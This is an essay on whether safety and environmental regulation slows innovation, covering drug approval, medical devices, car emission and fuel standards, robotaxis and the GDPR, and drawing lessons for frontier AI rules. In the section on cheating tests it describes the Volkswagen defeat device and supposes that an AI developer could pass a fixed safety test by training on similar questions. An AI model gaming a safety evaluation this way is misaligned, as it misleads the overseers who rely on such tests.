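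Whether firms invent technology or buy it also depends on how mature the existing technology is. In *Adopt or innovate*, a later study of British companies, Calel argues that the earlier permit systems led firms to buy existing equipment because pollution control technology was already mature. Under the EU carbon market, where the technology was less mature, regulated companies increased their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20–30% and adopted little existing technology. Methods for making AI safe are imperfect and still changing, so they are closer to the carbon case.

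The largest response followed an international treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required governments to freeze and then roughly halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and solvents. In 1990, governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) studied how the treaty affected research on substitutes by tracking 14 candidate molecules in scientific articles and American patents. She compared them with molecules that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. In an early version of the analysis, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group.

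Dugoua concludes that almost all the research on CFC substitutes came after the treaty, contrary to accounts that industry accepted it because substitutes were ready. She also concludes that this research made compliance cheaper and allowed governments to tighten their targets. A plausible reason for the difference from the carbon market is that a firm could keep emitting carbon for €10 a tonne, while a maker of CFCs faced losing about half its market under the first targets and all of it under the later ones. The treaty set the limits and left companies to find the replacements.

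If chemists moved to CFC substitutes from the comparison molecules, the comparison would overstate the increase by counting their move twice. For example, if two groups of molecules have 100 articles each and 20 articles' worth of work moves from one to the other, the totals become 120 and 80. The larger group is then 50% ahead, although the total amount of research hasn't changed. Such a shift alone is unlikely to explain an effect of several hundred per cent, but it could make the treaty look better for chemistry as a whole than it was.

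Dugoua's counts also don't show whether the new chemicals made better refrigerators. Most of this research measures innovation in meeting a rule, such as low-carbon patents, more efficient scrubbers or substitutes for a banned substance. The AI equivalent would be a count of papers on how to stop models from helping to build biological weapons, and that count could rise without any change in the Epoch index. Total patents, patents outside the regulated technology and plant productivity come closer to measuring improvement in the product, and none of them shows a large gain across firms in general.

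Studies of pollution rules don't settle the matter for AI, partly because a power station buys much of its technology from other companies. Calel and Dechezleprêtre checked about 12,000 likely suppliers and buyers of low-carbon technology and found no convincing effect on those companies' patenting in either direction. A frontier AI company develops both its models and many of its safety methods itself, using the same computers and often the same researchers. Its safety work therefore competes more directly with its capability work than pollution control competes with steelmaking, and a discovery in one is more likely to be useful in the other.

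## Did approval rules slow new drugs and medical devices?

Like frontier AI companies, drug companies invent the products that regulators check and spend heavily on research, so they are a closer comparison than power stations. A government agency must also approve many medical products before anyone can sell them, which is the kind of constraint that Sacks fears for AI. American drug law became much stricter in 1962, and over the next five years companies introduced less than half as many new drugs as in the previous five. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the fall the law caused. A comparison with Britain suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug.

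### The drug law of 1962

Since 1938, companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not reject the drug within sixty days, the company could sell it. Congress tightened the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Under the 1962 amendments, companies also had to prove that a drug worked. The FDA gained control over tests on people and over advertising claims, and its silence no longer counted as approval. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, report that the average time to approval rose from 7 months before the law to 27 months by 1967. They also counted the new drugs that contained a compound nobody had sold before:

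| Period | New drugs introduced in the US | Their share of all prescription drug sales at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs had tracked demand, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used that relationship to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

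This method wrongly attributes the effects of any other changes after 1962 to the law. The FDA first replied that only minor drugs had disappeared. If so, the remaining new drugs should have kept most of the sales, but their share of the market fell as steeply as their number. Sales are an imperfect guide because doctors can prescribe useless drugs, so Peltzman also checked ratings by hospitals, state medical panels and the American Medical Association, which classed fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after the law.

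The law could have kept some bad drugs off the market even though the percentage of new drugs that were ineffective didn't change. If that percentage was 10% throughout, patients received about 23 ineffective new drugs in the five years before the law and 8 in the five years from 1967. But they also received about 140 fewer effective ones. On these ratings, the law reduced good and bad drugs in the same proportion, a poor result for a rule meant to separate them.

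If the decline was real, it may still have had causes other than the approval rules. The FDA's commissioner later argued that companies had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed out that new drugs were also becoming rarer in England, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide alone would have made doctors and companies more cautious, even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly said that toxicology had become more sophisticated and expensive, and that companies would have run many of the new tests anyway to protect their reputations.

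### The comparison with Britain

All three explanations should apply to Britain as well as the United States. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British patients directly. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, but it didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Grabowski and colleagues therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, assuming that research took five years to produce a drug. Their figures imply the following costs:

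| Research spending per new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–1966 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–1970 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–1974 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose almost sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. If American costs had grown only as fast as British ones, a new drug would have cost about $12 million in the late 1960s, roughly half the actual cost of about $26 million. A more careful statistical analysis by Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law multiplied the cost by between 1.8 and 2.3. The law therefore mattered a great deal, as Peltzman argued, but he was wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

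The timing supports this reading. American costs quadrupled almost at once, whereas British costs rose by about 15% a year, with no clear break after thalidomide. When Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its costs more than doubled while American costs rose by about a third. But by then American companies were doing more of their research in Britain, so the two industries were harder to separate.

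The comparison covers only two countries and has errors in both directions. British companies also sold drugs in the United States, so the American law probably raised their costs too, which would make its effect look smaller. But the count leaves out drugs that American laboratories discovered but companies sold only abroad. After 1962, a growing share of American discoveries reached Britain before the United States, or never reached the United States. Some of the lost drugs had therefore been invented, but Americans couldn't buy them.

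Doubling the cost per drug reduces the rate of progress, because the same research budget produces half as many drugs every year. The extra 20 months of review cause only a one-off delay, unless they also change how much research companies do or what they choose to study.

### How a delay changes what companies study

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found such a change in cancer research. An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, so each year of testing leaves them one year less to sell the drug under patent. To win approval, a company must usually show that a cancer drug extends patients' lives. That takes much longer for patients with early cancer, who may survive for many years whether or not the drug works.

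For example, a trial in men with advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while one in men with early prostate cancer took 18. If a company had patented each treatment at the start of its trial, it would have had 17 years of patent protection left after the first trial and 2 after the second. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

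Across all cancers, the researchers counted nearly 12,000 trials from 1973 to 2011 for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 6,000 for patients whose cancer had not spread, and only about 500 aimed at preventing cancer. Among cancer types and stages, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

Evidence from blood cancers suggests that early cancers don't attract fewer trials simply because they are harder to study. The FDA has long accepted blood counts and bone marrow tests as evidence that a blood cancer drug works, so companies needn't wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers with longer survival did not attract less research than those with shorter survival. As far as the data can show, blood cancers were not generally easier to study either. Those with poor survival, where the quicker tests save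 little time, attracted about as many trials as other cancers with poor survival.

Long trials also deter governments, since everyone prefers earlier results. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and a further reduction of about 4.4% in privately funded ones. Budish and colleagues attribute the extra reduction in private trials to patents and companies' impatience, but can't tell which matters more. They estimate that each year of delay changes research investment by 7–23%, and that the longer delays led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone.

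So a delay can redirect research, as theories of directed technical change predict, even if the regulator has no view on what companies should study. A regulator that could check an AI model's safety quickly for coding but slowly for medicine would encourage developers to work on coding. The effect would differ in size for AI, because AI developers depend much less on 20-year patents. A three-month delay uses up about 1% of such a patent's term. But if a model earns back much of its cost in the few months before rivals catch up, as Ball argues, the same delay could cost its developer most of that income.

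Governments can make up for some of the time lost to approval without weakening the tests. The European Union does this for medicines by extending their protection, but not for medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of European device rules, describes a 2026 model in which a three-year extension for the highest-risk devices would increase work on new devices for the European market by about 13%, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions. The review notes that, until recently, the claim that Europe's newer device rules reduce innovation rested mostly on companies' own reports.

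Faster approval can also discourage invention when it applies to generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. *Peltzman Revisited* studied the easing of American rules on generics after a 2017 law. Many more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell, but the prospect of more competition reduced the reward for inventing a drug. The paper estimates that consumers gained more from the competition than they lost from reduced innovation. It also finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, although few products are as urgent as a vaccine in a pandemic.

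### The first device of its kind

The FDA sorts medical devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices must usually run clinical trials. For moderate-risk devices, a company generally has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For low-risk devices, it mainly has to register its factory.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. The cost of the delay equaled at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, the delay also took up 16–21% of the time the first company could expect to have the market to itself. That implies a lead of three to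 four years, much shorter than a patent's term.

Stern found that technological novelty explained little of the delay. The main problem seems to have been that the FDA wasn't sure how to judge different kinds of studies and companies weren't sure which data to collect. After the agency published guidelines for nine kinds of device, later applicants waited about 40% less, a reduction of 6.1 months. The FDA presumably writes guidelines once it has learned how to assess a device, so some of that reduction might have happened without them.

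The pioneer in effect pays for working out the test, and its competitors use the result for free. Small companies are less able to afford this. Smith School of Business reports that financially constrained firms were 25–52% less common among pioneers than among the companies that followed. This problem is likely to be worse for frontier AI, because methods of testing models are still changing. The first developer to seek approval for a new kind of capability might have to wait while the regulator decided how to test it. Published standards would shorten the wait without lowering the level of safety, but someone would have to write them before the model is ready.

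### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sometimes moves an established type of medical device to a less strictly regulated class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) uses these moves as natural experiments, comparing the reclassified devices with similar ones whose class stayed the same. In a survey cited in the paper, approval cost an average of $75 million in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one. Companies also had trouble predicting when the agency would act. For example, reclassifying one kind of soft contact lens took about ten years.

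After devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, patents and applications to sell new devices rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the comparison group. Applications jumped immediately, partly because companies already had products waiting, including some they sold in Europe. Patents rose gradually over several years, as one would expect if companies had started new research. The old rule had therefore held back both the sale of existing inventions and the creation of new ones. Only the delay in creating new inventions is a loss of capability in the sense used for AI here.

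Rogers found no sign that the extra patents displaced patents for similar devices. The extra patents were also better on average, since later patents cited them two to three times as often. When devices moved from the middle class to the lowest, patents rose less, by 62%, and chance could explain the increase in the paper's preferred comparison.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Some of the percentages are large because they start from small numbers. The entry of new firms, for example, rose by 600% from one firm every ten years for each type of device. The estimates have also changed between versions. An earlier draft, Rogers (2023), reported that patents received 330% to 1,070% more citations after a move to the lowest class, whereas the 2025 version reports 87%. The earlier draft also relied on only 13 moves out of the strictest class.

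These results probably overstate the effect a similar rule would have on frontier AI. After a device left the strictest class, companies with the least experience of FDA approval increased their applications by about 850%, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50%. In a separate comparison by company size, the smallest firms increased their patenting most. Frontier AI companies are large, well funded and able to hire regulatory experts, so the 50% figure is the better guide. The FDA also relaxed its rules only for established devices with fairly good safety records, so Rogers limits the findings to improvements in existing technology. They provide little evidence about radically new products.

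### Safety after deregulation, and the role of lawsuits

Moving devices from the strictest class to the middle one had no consistent effect on injuries. The preferred comparison suggested that hospitalisations rose, but the increase could have been due to chance. Devices moved from the middle class to the lowest became safer. Hospitalisations fell by 61–71%, and the chance that a type of device had at least one patent emphasising safety in a given year roughly doubled. Deaths also seemed to fall, but the estimate is imprecise because there had been only one death every five years per type of device.

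Rogers attributes much of this improvement to lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company with FDA clearance for a moderate-risk device could often cite that clearance as a defence in court. Makers of low-risk devices had no clearance to cite, so deregulation exposed them to claims that the old rule had blocked. Large companies made the biggest safety gains, which fits this explanation because they have more to lose from lawsuits. Devices deregulated in 2015 had lacked this legal protection even before the change, and their safety did not improve.

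Liability gives small companies less reason to prevent harm, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a device has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and $500,000 of extra safety work would remove the risk. A company with $1 billion in assets would pay $1 million in damages on average, so it does the work. A company with $10 million would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the claim, so its expected loss is only $100,000 and it saves money by leaving the device as it is. If FDA clearance blocks all claims, neither company has a financial reason to do more than the rule requires.

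Liability can cost a device company up to 3.8% of its revenue, and Rogers cites work by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo which found that the risk of lawsuits discourages innovation and can threaten smaller firms. But for devices moved to the lowest class, replacing approval with liability seems to have improved safety without reducing invention. This somewhat supports Sacks's preference for product liability over approval rules for AI.

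It supports that preference only for harms a company can pay for. An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would take ordinary injuries seriously, but if its model helped someone cause a pandemic, the damage could exceed everything it owned, so for that risk it would be in the same position as the small device maker. Safety also improved most in mature devices, whose makers already knew how the devices failed. Rogers expects early deregulation to encourage innovation but increase risk, because companies can't easily prevent failures nobody has discovered.

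### Does approval create demand?

Defenders of strict review argue that it can encourage innovation by giving buyers confidence in new products. The problem is similar to the earlier one of a hospital that can't tell a carefully tested AI model from a carelessly tested one. Suppose half of all new heart implants are worth $1,000 more to a patient than the existing model, and half are worth $800 less. If nobody can tell which is which, a new implant is worth only $100 more on average, so hospitals will pay at most $100 extra for it. With a trustworthy trial, a good implant could sell for the full $1,000 extra and a bad one would never reach patients, so before the trial the company could expect an extra $500 per patient instead of $100.

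With 10,000 patients, the gain is $4 million, so a $2 million trial would pay for itself. With 2,000 patients, the gain is only $800,000, and the company would not develop the implant if the rule required the trial. So the same requirement would encourage new products in large markets and prevent them in small ones. A company could run the trial voluntarily, but hospitals might not believe results that no regulator had checked.

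Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, looked for this effect in stents, the small tubes that hold open blocked arteries. In an article for the London School of Economics, they explain that American approval required a large randomised trial, while European approval often needed only laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group. They found signs that doctors learned something valuable from the stricter American tests. They estimated that American requirements were close to the level that most benefits buyers and sellers combined, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. This is good evidence that a strict test can be worthwhile, but it doesn't establish that the test led to more inventions, since patients may be better off with fewer stents that doctors understand well.

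Approval may also help young companies raise money. *Why Learning How to Chase Butterflies Matters*, a commentary on research into medical start-ups, argues that regulators give a company economic value when they approve its product, and that investors profit from this. Revenue also seems to affect invention. In *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts*, Rogers and Yunan Ji found that after Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, sharply cut what it paid for some devices, companies introduced 29% fewer new models and filed about 80% fewer patents. Approval could plausibly encourage invention if it increased sales enough.

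When the FDA relaxed its rules for the devices that Rogers studied, more companies entered the market. This suggests that the confidence buyers gain from approval doesn't usually outweigh the burden of getting it. But hospitals had used those devices for years and could judge them from experience, so they learned little from official approval. Buyers learn more from the approval of a new, high-risk product such as a stent. Frontier models are more like stents in this respect, because they are new and hard for buyers to assess. However, developers already sell them widely without official approval, so any extra demand would have to come from cautious customers, such as hospitals and banks, that now hold back because they can't judge the risk.

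## Did emission and safety rules produce better cars?

The FDA judges products that already exist, but in 1970 the US Congress set car pollution limits that no existing technology could meet. Such limits are called technology-forcing standards. Carmakers met the main limits five or six years late. They ended up making much cleaner cars with computer-controlled engines, but their new cars drove noticeably worse for part of the 1970s.

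### The 90% target

Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 cars, according to EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973). A similar cut in nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, was due a year later. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the limits could stop American car production. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, Congress knew that the technology didn't exist and thought only a deadline would produce it. MECA represents companies that make emission controls, so it has an interest in presenting the rules as a success.

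The law allowed the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if carmakers couldn't meet them. The agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to find out whether they could. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that this was hard because a legal settlement had forbidden carmakers since 1969 to share research on emission controls, which made information scarce. But the ban meant that no company could count on its rivals to fail. Honda soon had an engine that met the 1975 limits without any special exhaust equipment, while American companies were still asking for more time.

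The EPA refused the carmakers' first requests for a delay, and they went to court. In April 1973, the agency granted a one-year delay but imposed interim limits. More postponements followed. In 1977, Congress set final deadlines of 1980 for unburned fuel and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* describes the law's record until then as one of missed standards, moved deadlines and court disputes.

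Yet the interim limits were strict enough that almost all carmakers fitted catalytic converters in 1975. A converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe, coated inside with metals such as platinum. The first ones turned carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water, but did little to reduce nitrogen oxides.

The three-way catalyst, which became standard around 1981, removes all three pollutants. It works well only if the engine burns about 14.7 grams of air for every gram of petrol. With more air, the catalyst stops removing nitrogen oxides, and with less, it can't burn off the other two pollutants. The mechanical carburettors of the time couldn't hold that ratio while a car sped up and slowed down, so carmakers added an oxygen sensor to the exhaust and a small computer that kept correcting the fuel supply.

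Engineers could then use the computer for other things, such as timing the spark to save fuel. Equitable Growth (2016), a history from an American think tank, traces the computer-controlled engines of the 1980s and 1990s back to emission control. This is the clearest case so far of a constraint that improved the product as a whole, much like a negative alignment tax. But computer chips were getting cheaper anyway, and the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 gave carmakers another reason to control precisely how engines burned fuel. The law probably brought engine computers forward by some years, but carmakers would very likely have adopted them without it.

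### Why carmakers took the threat seriously

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that how a government implements such a standard strongly affects which technologies companies develop and how widely those technologies spread. They compare the emission limits with the airbag mandate of 1969. Regulators soon ordered carmakers to provide automatic protection for people in front seats by July 1973. Successive governments then postponed, withdrew and revived the requirement, and front airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

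A likely reason for the difference is that Congress had written the emission limits into law and the EPA could delay them by only a year, whereas the airbag mandate was a department's own rule, which the department could change. Suppose research to meet a standard costs a company $100 million and missing the deadline would cost it $1 billion in lost sales. The research is worthwhile if the company sees more than a 10% chance that the government will enforce the deadline. If every company fails, enforcement becomes unlikely, since no government wants to close an industry. If one company succeeds, as Honda did, the threat becomes believable again. The same incentives would apply to the few companies that build frontier AI if they faced a technology-forcing standard.

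Airbags have saved many lives, but early ones inflated hard enough to kill some children and small adults. This was partly because carmakers had designed the bags to pass a crash test that used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man.

The emission limits also increased patenting. In *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) studied emission-control patents under American standards issued between 1970 and 1998 and found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated. The EU carbon market had no convincing effect on suppliers, perhaps because it was much milder. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007) concluded that American companies had become more innovative relative to foreign ones, which they took as support for the Porter hypothesis.

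The patent evidence supports only the weak version, because the patents were for cleaner exhaust. American carmakers lost much of their home market to Japanese companies during the same period. The emission limits applied to every car sold in the country, including imports, so they did not put American companies at a special disadvantage. An American safety standard for AI products could also cover Chinese models sold in the United States. It would not restrict what Chinese companies develop at home, which is what worries Sacks.

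### What drivers lost

Before catalysts, carmakers reduced pollution mainly by adjusting the engine, for example by burning less fuel with the same air or delaying the spark. Cars became harder to start and hesitated when drivers accelerated. *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Automobile Emissions Standards* (Bresnahan and Yao, 1985) estimates the dollar value of this lost drivability under the standards of 1972 to 1981. For the first standards of the 1970s, the loss was greater than the cost of the pollution-control equipment and the extra fuel. Car quality later recovered as technology improved, so later standards cost much less than people had believed.

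The early, weaker emission limits harmed driving more than the later, stricter ones. This fits Porter and van der Linde's view of strict and lax rules, except that the new technology began with the catalytic converter, an end-of-pipe device of the kind they considered inferior. Once the converter cleaned the exhaust, engineers no longer had to weaken the engine to cut emissions. Similarly, a separate safety filter might harm an AI model's abilities less than training the model to be cautious.

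The pattern also differs from the lasting losses considered earlier for AI, because car quality fell and then recovered. A study that stopped in 1974 would have greatly overstated the long-run loss of quality, while a simple comparison of 1970 and 1981 cars would have understated it.

### Did fuel economy rules speed up technology or redirect it?

Since 1975, American law has also set standards for the average fuel economy of each company's new cars. Fuel economy alone understates the technical progress that followed. Between 1980 and 2004, the average fuel economy of new passenger vehicles rose by less than 6.5%, according to NBER's summary of *Automobiles on Steroids*, a study by the economist Christopher Knittel. Over the same period, the horsepower of the average new car rose by 80% and its weight by 12%.

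Heavier and more powerful cars burn more fuel, so carmakers can use a better engine to save fuel or to move a bigger car faster. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimated this trade-off and used it to work out how much the technology improved. If cars had kept their 1980 weight and power, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% by 2006, or about 1.8% a year. A car that got 20 miles per gallon in 1980 could have reached almost 32, but with the actual average improvement up to 2004, it would have reached about 21.

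Customer demand largely determined how carmakers used the progress. Knittel notes that when petrol prices rose by over 70% between 2004 and 2008, the fuel economy of new cars rose by roughly 10%, more than it had in the previous 24 years. Many buyers had also moved to pickups and other light trucks, which had looser fuel standards and grew from about 20% of sales in 1980 to over 51% in 2004. A safety rule for AI that covered only some kinds of model could similarly shift developers and customers towards the others.

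Klier and Linn (2015), in *The Effect of Vehicle Fuel Economy Standards on Technology Adoption*, found that recent American and European fuel standards changed both the rate and the direction of technology adoption. Carmakers adopted fuel-saving technology faster, but they also gave up some power. The following example assumes that a carmaker can exchange 1% of fuel economy for 1% of power:

| Improvement per year | Fuel economy | Power | Total |
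|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Standard changes the direction only | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Standard changes the direction and the rate | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

In the last row, technology improves faster than it would have without the standard, but a buyer who cares only about power is worse off. A capability index would also show a slowdown if AI developers put their extra progress into safety.

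Klier and Linn measured how quickly carmakers put technology into their cars, and much of that technology already existed. A standard can speed up adoption by making companies install an available engine part they had not been using. Frontier AI developers probably have fewer finished improvements that they aren't already using.

### Cheating on the test

Official ratings overstated how much European cars improved under an EU emissions standard. The standard, announced in the 2000s and due to take full effect in 2015, aimed to cut cars' carbon dioxide emissions by 18%. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, examined the European market from 1998 to 2011 and found that carmakers had reduced official emission ratings by 14%, partly with better technology, partly by gaming the laboratory test, and hardly at all by selling smaller cars. Real emissions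 fell by less than the ratings, and the standard missed its target.

In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official test and fully switched on the emission controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Around 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Running the controls all the time would have used more fuel and worn out parts sooner, so Volkswagen had only pretended to solve the usual trade-off between clean exhaust and a good car. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions on real journeys.

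Gaming makes a rule look cheaper than it is. In Reynaert's economic model, a more realistic test would have forced carmakers to adopt more expensive technology, and both they and their customers would have lost more. But the additional cut in pollution would have made the standard worthwhile, whereas as enforced it did more harm than good. So evidence that a safety constraint barely slows a technology is incomplete without evidence that the constraint improved safety. An AI developer could pass a fixed safety test by training its model on similar questions, with almost no loss of capability and little benefit to anyone.

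### Accidents and driverless cars

Some defenders of safety rules argue that accidents slow a technology more than rules do. If so, a rule that prevents a bad accident could speed up progress even though it delays every product. Driverless cars may offer evidence, because they are AI systems that need permission to operate. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy them, and separate approval from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

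Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had both when one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver had hit her first and thrown her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped after hitting her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

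Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, kept growing. By February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and by October it operated in 15 cities, as Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports. Rules and safety problems have both interrupted that growth:

| Interruption | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's driverless service | Accident, then loss of permits | Permanent |
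| Waymo's entry into new parts of California | Wait for the second state approval | Almost 9 months |
| Waymo's freeway rides, first pause | Cars entered construction zones in May 2026 | About 2 months |
| Waymo's freeway rides, second pause | Cars entered construction zones again in November 2026 | No end date yet |

The approval process delayed Waymo by less than the nine months between its two approvals. When the DMV cleared the new areas in November 2025, Waymo expected to open to riders in San Diego in mid-2026 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The second approval came in August (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*), and San Diego opened at the start of September, two or three months later than planned. Denver and Tampa, which needed no approval from California, opened at the same time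 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

The accident appears to have done far more damage than the wait. Suppose a safety rule delays a company by three months, and an accident would stop it for four years. On average, the rule saves at least as much time as it takes if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 6.25 percentage points, because 6.25% of 48 months is three months. But if a rival only six months behind carries on, the accident delays the technology by six months instead of 48. The rule would then have to lower the chance by at least 50 percentage points, assuming it delays the rival as well. Cruise's accident ended the company, but robotaxis kept spreading. The case for safety rules on grounds of speed is therefore much stronger when they prevent accidents so serious that governments would stop every company.

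The effects of accidents are also hard to separate from the effects of rules, since Cruise's accident affected the company largely through its permits. In an even clearer example, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November after several drove into a construction zone and one tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that there were no collisions. These incidents might not have stopped the service if there were no regulator, and a stricter regulator might have required Waymo to solve the problem before offering freeway rides.

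The ban may still lead to a better product. A car that recognises a closed lane is safer and drives better, so Waymo has to improve its main product to satisfy the DMV. Safety and capability overlap less in a language model that refuses to help with a weapon. Pressure also doesn't guarantee a solution. Waymo had already recalled its cars over construction zones in June, and on 30 November it was still working on a lasting remedy for its freeway problem (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

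Comparing two companies can't prove that accidents matter more than rules. Cruise differed from Waymo in its technology, its candour with regulators and its owner's willingness to keep paying for losses, and any of these could explain why only one survived. Nobody can count the accidents that California's permits prevented, or the companies that never started because they would have needed a permit. According to the California State Assembly, the number of companies with a permit to test with a human driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, but companies also leave because they run out of money or fall behind competitors.

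Comparing states with different rules would be a better test if the states were independent of each other, but they are not entirely. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that after California's order, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market too. One state's rule and a few incidents on its roads therefore affected passengers in Phoenix and Miami.

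## What have data protection and AI laws done to software innovation?

Research on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar problem, because companies outside Europe also changed their products to comply. The law took effect in May 2018. Any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU needs a lawful basis for doing so, such as their consent, and must protect the data and often delete it on request. Fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

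The GDPR protects privacy, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of rules about dangerous AI. But it imposes broad legal duties on software companies, and economists have had several years to study it. Most find that it reduced the number of new products and the funding of young companies, although the best-known estimate is probably much too high. They have not measured whether it held back the most advanced software.

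### Did the GDPR empty the app store?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Before the GDPR took effect, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter. In the quarter when it took effect, 600,000 disappeared, and by the end of 2018 the store had lost about a third of its apps. The number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2%.

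Janßen and colleagues looked for a group of apps that the GDPR had not affected, and couldn't find one. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers took this as a sign that the law had affected apps worldwide, but it could equally mean that something else was removing apps everywhere.

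Google's own policies are an obvious possible explanation for the loss of apps. According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth in the quarters after the law.

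Janßen and colleagues had other evidence that the GDPR was responsible. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that didn't, and the apps that disappeared had received fewer updates. But Google was removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, which would have produced the same patterns. Stronger evidence comes from their survey of 650 German app developers, in which one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The law therefore did lead developers to withdraw some apps, but far fewer than a third of the store. The apps that left around that time accounted for only about 3% of total usage.

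The fall in new apps is better evidence, because the number also halved in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But a general slowdown in the app business could have caused the fall. The number of new apps was already falling before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or perhaps for unrelated reasons.

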